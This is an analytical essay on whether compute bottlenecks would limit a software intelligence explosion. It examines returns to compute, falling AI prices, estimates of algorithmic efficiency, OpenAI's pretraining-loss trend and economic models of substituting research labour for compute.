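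Returns to compute are also not proportional when a job requires a minimum level of ability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test of six models, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index, on real tasks from its own staff. None met Epoch's standard for employees. An employer who needs that standard gains little from running twice as many copies, but a somewhat better model might be able to do the job. A modest increase in training compute could therefore be worth much more than a proportional increase in copies when models are close to the required level, and could be worth less when they are far from it.

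Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues the opposite: "Compute scaling is the key to AI progress," though it adds that other factors, such as algorithms and data, are important too. This claim is about making better models, so it can be true even if compute behaves much like electricity for a customer who only runs them.

### What proportional returns would imply

The commodity view also holds that a lead in compute does not compound, but proportional returns don't quite imply that. A company can use the money its chips earn to buy more chips, which then earn more money. Proportional returns only rule out a rising growth rate.

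Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute and spends everything it earns on more compute. The table compares three rules for how its earnings depend on how much compute it has. Under each rule, the company earns enough in the first year to buy 40 more units.

| Stock of compute | Earnings rise more slowly than the stock | Earnings proportional to the stock | Earnings rise faster than the stock |
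|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 year | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| After 2 years | 187 | 196 | 206 |
| After 3 years | 242 | 274 | 325 |
| After 4 years | 304 | 384 | 559 |
| Growth in year 4 | 26% | 40% | 72% |

(The yearly earnings are 4 × K^0.5, 0.4 × K and 0.04 × K^1.5, where K is the stock.)

With proportional returns, the stock grows exponentially, by 40% every year. A competitor that starts with 200 units and follows the same rule will always have exactly twice as much. In an explosion, the growth rate would rise over time, as in the last column. Continuous growth can be written as dK/dt = sK^p, where K is the stock and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if p equals 1 and slower than exponential if p is below 1. If p is above 1, K grows without limit in a finite time, though no real process could do this for long because something else would run out.

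Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. That is very fast by the standards of almost any other industry, but it is compatible with a constant growth rate. Outside investors paid for much of that growth, so it is weak evidence of what compute earns. We could conclude that an explosion had begun only if the growth rate kept rising because of what the AI itself produced, for example if AI systems doing research found better algorithms faster and faster.

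The table is also based on a fixed chip price, however many chips the company buys. When supply is tight, a large buyer pushes up the price, so doubling spending buys less than double the compute. This effect alone could make the middle column the same as the first.

### The falling price of a given capability

The price of AI has fallen far faster than the price of chips. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games such as chess. It estimates that this cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents.

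The rate of decline varies with the task and with how long ago a model first reached the score. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games. The price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the early decline is steep because companies can charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because their data leave out the earliest years. They also found that prices fell faster for higher scores, by 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

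Cheaper chips explain little of the fall in AI prices. At 49% more performance per dollar each year, chips alone would take more than six years to cut prices 13-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold fall per year to better algorithms, and the rest to better hardware and stronger competition. AI itself may now contribute to these savings. Latent Space's *GPT 5.6 price cut by 20%-80%* reports OpenAI's findings on how GPT-5.6 made its own serving more efficient.

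*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips 2026) shows that token prices fell in 2026 while chip rents rose. Phillips attributes the drop in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A price war can push prices below cost, so part of the drop may be temporary. An economist made a similar point in reply to Roodman and Bye, arguing that if investors are covering the companies' losses, prices exaggerate how much cheaper the technology has become.

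The decline supports the commodity view for someone who wants a capability that already exists. At 13-fold a year, a job that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Anyone who can wait will need much less compute, so a lead based on a particular capability does not last long. The decline also counts against the idea that output is proportional to compute over time, because the amount of work a chip can do keeps increasing.

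The best available model is getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models on benchmarks rises 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. Falling prices can only be estimated for a score that some model has already reached. Until then, no one can buy the capability, and a lab that wants it first must pay for the research and training that might produce it.

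## Whether better algorithms can replace compute

Better algorithms can substitute for more compute when the goal is to reproduce a capability that already exists. A software intelligence explosion would require them to do the same for a lab that already has the best model and wants to improve on it, and it is less clear that they can.

### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Researchers measure the gain from a new method by estimating how much compute the old method would have needed to match the new model, then dividing that by the compute the new model used. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, the company would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match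 the 2026 model with those methods. The efficiency gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

Outside researchers rarely see a company's scaling curves, so they compare published results. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 results from language models of 2012 to 2023 on two standard text datasets. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency per year (1.8 to 5.3). Even so, they concluded that growth in compute had improved performance more than better algorithms had.

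Newer estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2- to 6-fold a year from a 2024 study, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6-fold a year for modern models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) bases its estimate on the falling price of running open models that reach a fixed score on science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, it estimates a 3.2-fold gain a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold.

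*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) took the most direct approach, looking for models that matched an earlier model's capabilities with less training compute. The savings ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because few models qualify. It also warns against careless extrapolation, since a fivefold saving between two models released a month apart would imply a saving of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

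The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues measured only how well models predict text, while measures of capability can also include gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A more serious problem is that all the estimates come from years when training compute was also growing. If some methods help only in large training runs, part of the measured gain depended on that growth and would not appear on a fixed stock of chips.

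### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues' results imply that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced this gain. They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers replace one part of a model with an alternative, often an older one, and measure how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. Their test model had only 3.6 million parameters and was a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models.

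| Part of the model or its training | Newer version | Older version | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) | SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17-fold |
| Position encoding (how the model represents word order) | Rotary | Sinusoidal | 1.44-fold |
| Normalization (rescaling numbers to keep training stable) | Before each step | After each step | 1.87-fold |
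| Optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters) | AdamW | SGD | 1.67-fold |
| Learning-rate schedule (how the size of adjustments changes over time) | Cosine decay | Two older schedules | Under 1.05-fold |

Together these changes achieve less than the table suggests. When the team reversed the activation function, position encoding, normalization and schedule at once, the modern version was only 1.33 times more efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would give 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might perform far worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates the value of each new part.

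At this small scale, the modern transformer was also 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Estimates from other studies add about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times smaller than the historical estimate.

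To explain the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of many sizes and fitted a power law to each design. By their fits, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 19% for a transformer but only 14% for an LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the compute that developers typically used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. A transformer with older parts had almost the same slope as the modern one, so the improvements in the table seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any scale.

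A second gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others recommended spending most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a lab that followed this advice would make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues later showed that labs should increase both about equally, by a factor of roughly 3.2 each. The earlier rule wasted little compute at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but more and more in larger runs.

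Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated all of these gains to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of a notable model's training compute in 2023.

| Source of the gain | Size at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correcting the balance between model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
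| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

(The gains multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm.)

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the estimate from Ho and colleagues. Better data, better tokens or many small inventions could account for the difference. The original estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues cite Whitfill's argument that larger training runs also tended to use more efficient methods, and that correcting for this could reduce the measured progress about tenfold.

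The exact total is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the results were extrapolated to training runs tens of thousands of times larger. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, the total would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curves still had to match the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. In all of these variations, most of the gain still comes from the two changes that depend on scale. The experiments left out changes in data and covered inventions only up to 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress.

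Because efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Suppose a lab trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer each year without inventing anything. Its efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary transformer, because it is always about twice as efficient. A steady exponential trend in algorithmic efficiency therefore doesn't prove that researchers are steadily producing new ideas.

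Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, and that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones. But a leading lab with a fixed stock of chips can still benefit from methods that work better at larger scale. If it can already do very large training runs, it gets the large-scale benefit as soon as it adopts such a method. It misses only the additional benefit that more compute would have brought later.

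### Progress on the same chips

Davidson's main example, again with invented numbers, illustrates how much that additional benefit matters. A mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times more efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times more efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Researchers discover the design when the largest runs use 10²² FLOP. Developers then increase their compute a thousandfold and record a fourfold efficiency gain.

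During a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay about the same after the discovery, so the gain would be much smaller. Davidson puts it at 1.1-fold, which is a little too pessimistic for this example because that is the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. If the gain rises smoothly between the two given points, it would be about 1.8-fold at 10²² FLOP. Either way, someone who treated the fourfold gain as the normal result of research would overestimate r, the returns to research, and might predict an explosion when progress would fizzle out.

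Davidson accepts this argument but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare their newest methods with those of a few months or a year before. Over a year their compute might grow threefold, not a thousandfold. They could also remove the bias by training a smaller model with the new methods and last year's amount of compute. Suppose the company in the first example does this and finds that its 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the smaller model. The gain at constant compute is then 2.5-fold, compared with 3.3-fold by the usual measurement.

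Only methods discovered in the past year can bias a yearly comparison, since both years' methods include the older ones. Compute has had little time to grow since the new methods were discovered. As a rough check, the fits for LSTMs and transformers imply that the transformer's advantage grows with about the 0.28 power of compute. A thousandfold increase in compute therefore makes the advantage seven times larger, while a threefold increase makes it only 36% larger. Few inventions are likely to depend on scale as strongly as the transformer did, so the usual bias in a yearly measurement should be smaller than 36%.

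However, Davidson is guessing how companies make these measurements, and asks them to publish what their new methods achieve with the previous year's compute. A method can also look mediocre or even harmful in small runs and become valuable only in larger ones. Even with better measurements, labs that could not increase their compute might never discover such methods.

Davidson (2026) takes seriously the possibility that progress depends on methods that emerge only at new scales. In November 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of progress at Anthropic. Davidson writes in *Updates from METR report* that the study's evidence of faster research does not settle the question. METR did say that it foresaw no bottlenecks, which Davidson counts as some evidence against the possibility.

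### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), provided data for a harder test. It gives the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same set of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. The company published the figures partly to support its proposal that developers agree on limits based on loss, although the figures also help competitors see how far it has got.

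The measure is log-perplexity, the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 10% has a loss of 2.30. The table takes OpenAI's figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and converts each one into the typical probability of the correct token.

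| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68–0.70 | 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR by fitting one straight line before February 2026 and another after. The loss fell by 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an internal OpenAI model out of the fit. METR now puts the speed-up at about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

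Scaling laws alone would predict a slowdown. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes power laws under which each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Suppose the reducible loss is 0.40 and each tenfold increase removes 30% of it. The first three increases lower the loss by 0.12, 0.084 and 0.059. If a lab multiplied its effective compute by ten every year, its loss would fall more slowly each year. For the fall to speed up, effective compute would have to grow by a larger factor each year.

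How much faster depends on the lowest loss that any model could reach on OpenAI's code, which nobody knows. The table below uses three possible values and starts from a loss of 0.90, close to GPT-4's. It again assumes that a tenfold increase removes 30% of the reducible loss, the rate implied by Hoffmann and colleagues' formula.

| Lowest possible loss | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.022 | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.156 |
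|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 24-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.6-fold | 110-fold |

These numbers are only a rough guide, because loss on code may follow a different curve. But they suggest that the slow period needs explaining as much as the fast one. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which is the product of 1.5-fold growth from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher investment and threefold from better algorithms. Until 2026, OpenAI's loss fell so slowly that the effective compute behind its base models seemed to be hardly growing. The faster rate after that would be unremarkable if the lowest possible loss is 0.3, but extraordinary if it is 0.6.

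Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the chart similarly. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years later, and steep improvement began with GPT-5.3. Much of the sevenfold ratio therefore comes from the slow improvement before 2026.

Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some progress in the slow period. The set of test code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI may also have changed its training data. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from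 choices such as how much code to include, and a model trained on more code should get better at predicting code in particular.

The chart also leaves out training FLOP, which would answer the question most directly. It plots loss against date, and Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can use the standard method to tell how much of the gain came from better algorithms and how much from larger training runs.

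### New methods, AI researchers or a backlog

The faster fall could be due to a run of important new algorithms, or to AI systems that helped OpenAI's staff do research more quickly. How much of the acceleration at AI companies is due to AI is disputed, but the timing fits the second explanation, since AI did more of the labs' coding in 2026 than in any earlier year. Both explanations could be true, because AI could have helped find the new algorithms.

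Pachocki's forecast is slight evidence against both of them as explanations of what happened in 2026. The post says an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If such an avalanche had already caused the fall in loss, it would be odd to describe it as a possibility for the following year.

LessWrong user gw (2026) argues for a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the point where the two lines in METR's chart meet. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and used chips that its earlier training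 runs had left idle. GPT-6.2 Astra followed Spud by about five or six months, enough time for another large training run of three or four months. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out.

Simple arithmetic supports gw's explanation. Algorithmic gains of threefold a year compound to ninefold over two years. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so two years of normal growth would be 25-fold. A lab that released both at once would increase its effective compute 225-fold, which exceeds even the highest requirement in the table above for a year at the faster rate. The backlog could therefore produce the whole break without any speedup in research. This only shows that the explanation is sufficient. gw does not claim that it is definitely true, and OpenAI has not published the compute figures that would confirm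 it.

If gw is right, the loss should stop falling so quickly once OpenAI has used up its backlog. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect a similar burst of catch-up growth if developers store up unused algorithms under a cap and then drop the cap. If AI-assisted research is the cause instead, the loss should keep falling quickly for as long as the AI researchers keep improving. A few more models from OpenAI would help tell these explanations apart.

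Other labs provide a second test of gw's explanation, because a lab that never stopped improving its pretraining should not have a backlog. On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR finds Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change may be less clear because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, roughly as gw's explanation would predict. But a backlog at OpenAI cannot explain any speedup at Anthropic, which would have to come from new algorithms, AI assistance or larger training runs. The two companies used different test data, so the sizes of their losses cannot be compared directly.

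Anthropic's case is also somewhat better evidence that algorithms can replace compute. Most Claude models of 2026 were trained with less than five times the compute used for GPT-4. If the same is true of the largest ones, better methods must account for most of their advantage over GPT-4.

If the backlog explanation is right, OpenAI's researchers kept finding better methods during the two years when the loss of its base models hardly moved, and those methods helped only once the company also managed to train larger models. This is ambiguous evidence that better algorithms need more compute, because OpenAI's total stock of chips was growing rapidly throughout, and its difficulty was in making large pretraining runs work. A lab with fixed compute and no such difficulty could have applied each new method as soon as it was ready.

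### Gains that pretraining loss misses

OpenAI's models improved a great deal during the years when their loss was nearly flat. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that Kaplan also says large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability scores while barely changing the loss.

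The trend in capability scores also broke, but earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress, with data starting in 2022 or later, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them. The data fitted best with one line for reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, did not accelerate.

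The capability scores began rising faster in 2024, while OpenAI's loss was flat, and their growth rate did not change noticeably in 2026, when the loss began to fall quickly. This is surprising if a lower loss makes a model more capable. In a note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons better over a long answer gets higher scores even if its loss is unchanged. Better use of tokens may have driven OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025, with pretraining then contributing a larger share, which would keep the overall rate of progress about the same.

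That would make the break in loss a much less dramatic sign of general AI progress. But this is still a hypothesis, and other explanations could also reconcile the measures. For example, if OpenAI's models mainly became better at predicting code, a broad capability score would change less than the loss on OpenAI's own code. Capability scores are also biased, because the three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study consist largely of programming and mathematics. Computers can check the answers to these tasks and reinforcement learning works well on them, so progress on other tasks may have been slower.

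Reasoning models come closest to showing that a new method can replace a larger training run. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. But these models produce far more tokens for each answer, so they replace training compute partly with inference compute. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would therefore have to run fewer copies of the model or fewer experiments.

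## Whether research labour can replace research compute

Finding better algorithms takes experiments, which use chips. If AI gave a lab a thousand times as much research labour but no more chips, the speed of its research would depend on how well extra thinking could make up for the experiments it couldn't run.

### Ceilings on research effort

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. For AI research it is:

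F = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is research effort, K is research compute, L is research labour, and α is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The parameter ρ determines how easily one input replaces the other, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1) and substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1). With equal weights, ρ = 0 gives the square-root rule from the earlier example of a lab with 400 units of labour and 100 of compute. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, the function approaches the other rule in that example, under which progress equals the smaller input.

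Suppose labour and compute both equal 1 today and have equal weights, and that labour then grows while compute stays fixed. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, so F approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. The table gives research effort as a multiple of today's.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
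|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No limit |

The rows differ little at ten times the labour but enormously at 100,000 times. So a small error in ρ hardly matters for predicting the first stage of automation, but it could change the prediction of whether an explosion continues.

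The ceiling also depends on the weight α. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that if a lab minimises its costs, the percentage gain in effort from 1% more compute equals compute's share of research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That would put α nearer to two-thirds than to a half. At two-thirds, the ceiling would fall to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4 and 7.6 for ρ = −0.2.

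Research labour can't be unlimited in practice, because AI researchers run on the lab's own chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI evidently thought more AI labour was worth giving up some experiments, though it didn't say how small the share had been at the start.

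More research effort also may not speed up progress proportionally. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two teams with the same inputs may do the same work, and a second copy of an idea adds almost nothing. This duplication would slow a very large number of AI researchers even if they had all the chips they wanted.

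### The analogy with manufacturing

Sceptics of a software explosion accept that better planning would get more out of a fixed stock of chips. But they argue that research would slow down once those gains ran out, because each new discovery takes more experiments than the last.

Epoch AI quantified this argument using an estimate from American manufacturing, where the economists Oberfield and Raval put σ between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson's essay for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), quotes the passage. If AI research were similar, Epoch AI wrote, a software explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not tell exactly how Epoch AI reached the tenfold figure, but the ceiling of 5.7 in the table has the same implication. Other economic estimates of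 ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings between about 2 and 100.

Epoch AI gave manufacturing only as an example and said it knew of no good estimate for AI research. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), which models the effect of AI on jobs in developing countries, cites a later range of 0.5 to 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval, but warns that their figures describe traditional capital and may not apply to AI. There is also reason to expect a different figure for AI research, because a researcher can test an idea on a small model before paying for a large one, and a washing machine factory has no obvious equivalent.

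### What four labs paid for

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. It used 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, covering OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Eleven of the observations came from DeepMind.

Their method relies on prices. A lab that wants a given amount of research effort at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the size of that response reveals σ:

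ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 0.5, the lab increases compute per employee by 41%, so its spending on compute falls relative to its wage bill. If σ is 2, it quadruples compute per employee, and its spending on compute doubles relative to its wage bill.

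Whitfill and Wu had to guess at much of their data. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other staff. For wages, they used the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where these existed, and otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They priced compute at what cloud companies charged for the chips each lab was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed. They estimated training compute by adding up Epoch AI's figures for each lab's notable models. They had almost no data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every lab and year, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They also assumed that AI did no research work before 2025.

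Whitfill and Wu fitted two models. In the baseline model, labour combines with research compute, as in the formula above. In the second, labour combines with the number of experiments that the lab can run near the scale of its largest models:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

The factor x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. In this model, larger AI systems need larger experiments, so a lab that increases its research compute tenfold while also making its training runs ten times larger can run no more experiments than before.

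| Data | σ, baseline model | σ, frontier-experiment model |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wage levels to correct for outside influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

In the baseline model, labour can easily replace compute. With equal weights and σ = 2.58, a thousand times the labour would raise research effort about 330-fold. In the frontier-experiment model, σ is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the lowest value the theory allows. At zero, extra labour achieves nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments. A software explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case human researchers could have started one by themselves, which Whitfill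 and Wu consider fairly implausible.

### Why the two models disagree

Both models describe the same spending, in which wages took up a shrinking share, but they differ in which input labs need. In one, labs need compute. They spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it became much cheaper relative to wages, as buyers do when one input can substitute for another. In the other, labs need near-frontier experiments. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as buyers do when they can't replace an input that is becoming more expensive.

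Whitfill and Wu do not settle which model is right. The baseline has better data, but controlling for training compute completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the baseline were correct. In an online discussion of the work, they said they would choose the frontier-experiment model if they had to, and that compute could be a major bottleneck. They also admitted that this reasoning is weak, because adding a control can make an estimate worse if both models are wrong.

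The frontier estimate has a more basic weakness. Research compute is assumed to be a third of training compute throughout these data, so the number of near-frontier experiments changes only through x. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. It also means that when the regression holds training compute constant, research compute is constant too, and only headcount can vary. A σ near zero then means that labs with a given amount of training compute did not employ fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute. Fast-growing labs competing for scarce researchers might have behaved this way whatever the true σ was.

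The one-third figure is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%, which would make research compute nine times training compute. An error in the ratio would affect the estimate of σ only if the error changed over the years.

The baseline result is not secure either. Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks give similar results, but σ falls to 0.89 with the alternative compute price, which would make labour and compute complements. The standard error is 0.10, so σ could also be slightly above 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of about 325, which would allow a very large but not unlimited acceleration.

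One reader calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, when the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that the underestimate would not affect σ as long as its size was unrelated to prices, but agreed that it should make people less confident in the result. Another reader doubted that labs minimise costs as the method requires. Anthropic spends more on chips than on researchers, but this reader guessed that it would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips. Whitfill and Wu accepted that difficulty hiring quickly or bulk discounts on chips could bias their estimates.

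In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill, Wu and seven other economists and AI researchers call the pair's 2025 findings "inconclusive". That seems right, because the 2025 study mainly shows that the answer depends on whether the scarce input is computing power or large experiments.

### Getting more from each experiment

Davidson's most important reply to the sceptics is that researchers need compute only to run experiments, and the amount an experiment needs is not fixed. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, test ideas on smaller models and stop a failing run early. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* also mentioned catching subtle bugs and concentrating on improvements that don't need large experiments, such as changes to the software around a model.

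In Whitfill and Wu's second model, all of this would raise x. They treat x as fixed, which in effect assumes that AI researchers would be no better than people at learning from small experiments. If AI raised x tenfold, the lab would have the equivalent of ten times as many frontier experiments. Research effort could then rise tenfold on the same chips, even with σ at zero, if labour also grew. Much of the dispute about σ is therefore about how far x can rise.

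Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. This suggests a limit on how far research labour can replace compute. The finding fits the evidence that the transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run.

Davidson also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When a lab doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, it can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. If A stands for algorithmic efficiency, research effort becomes F(AK, AL), which equals A × F(K, L). Both inputs grow together, so no fixed input imposes a ceiling, whatever the value of σ.

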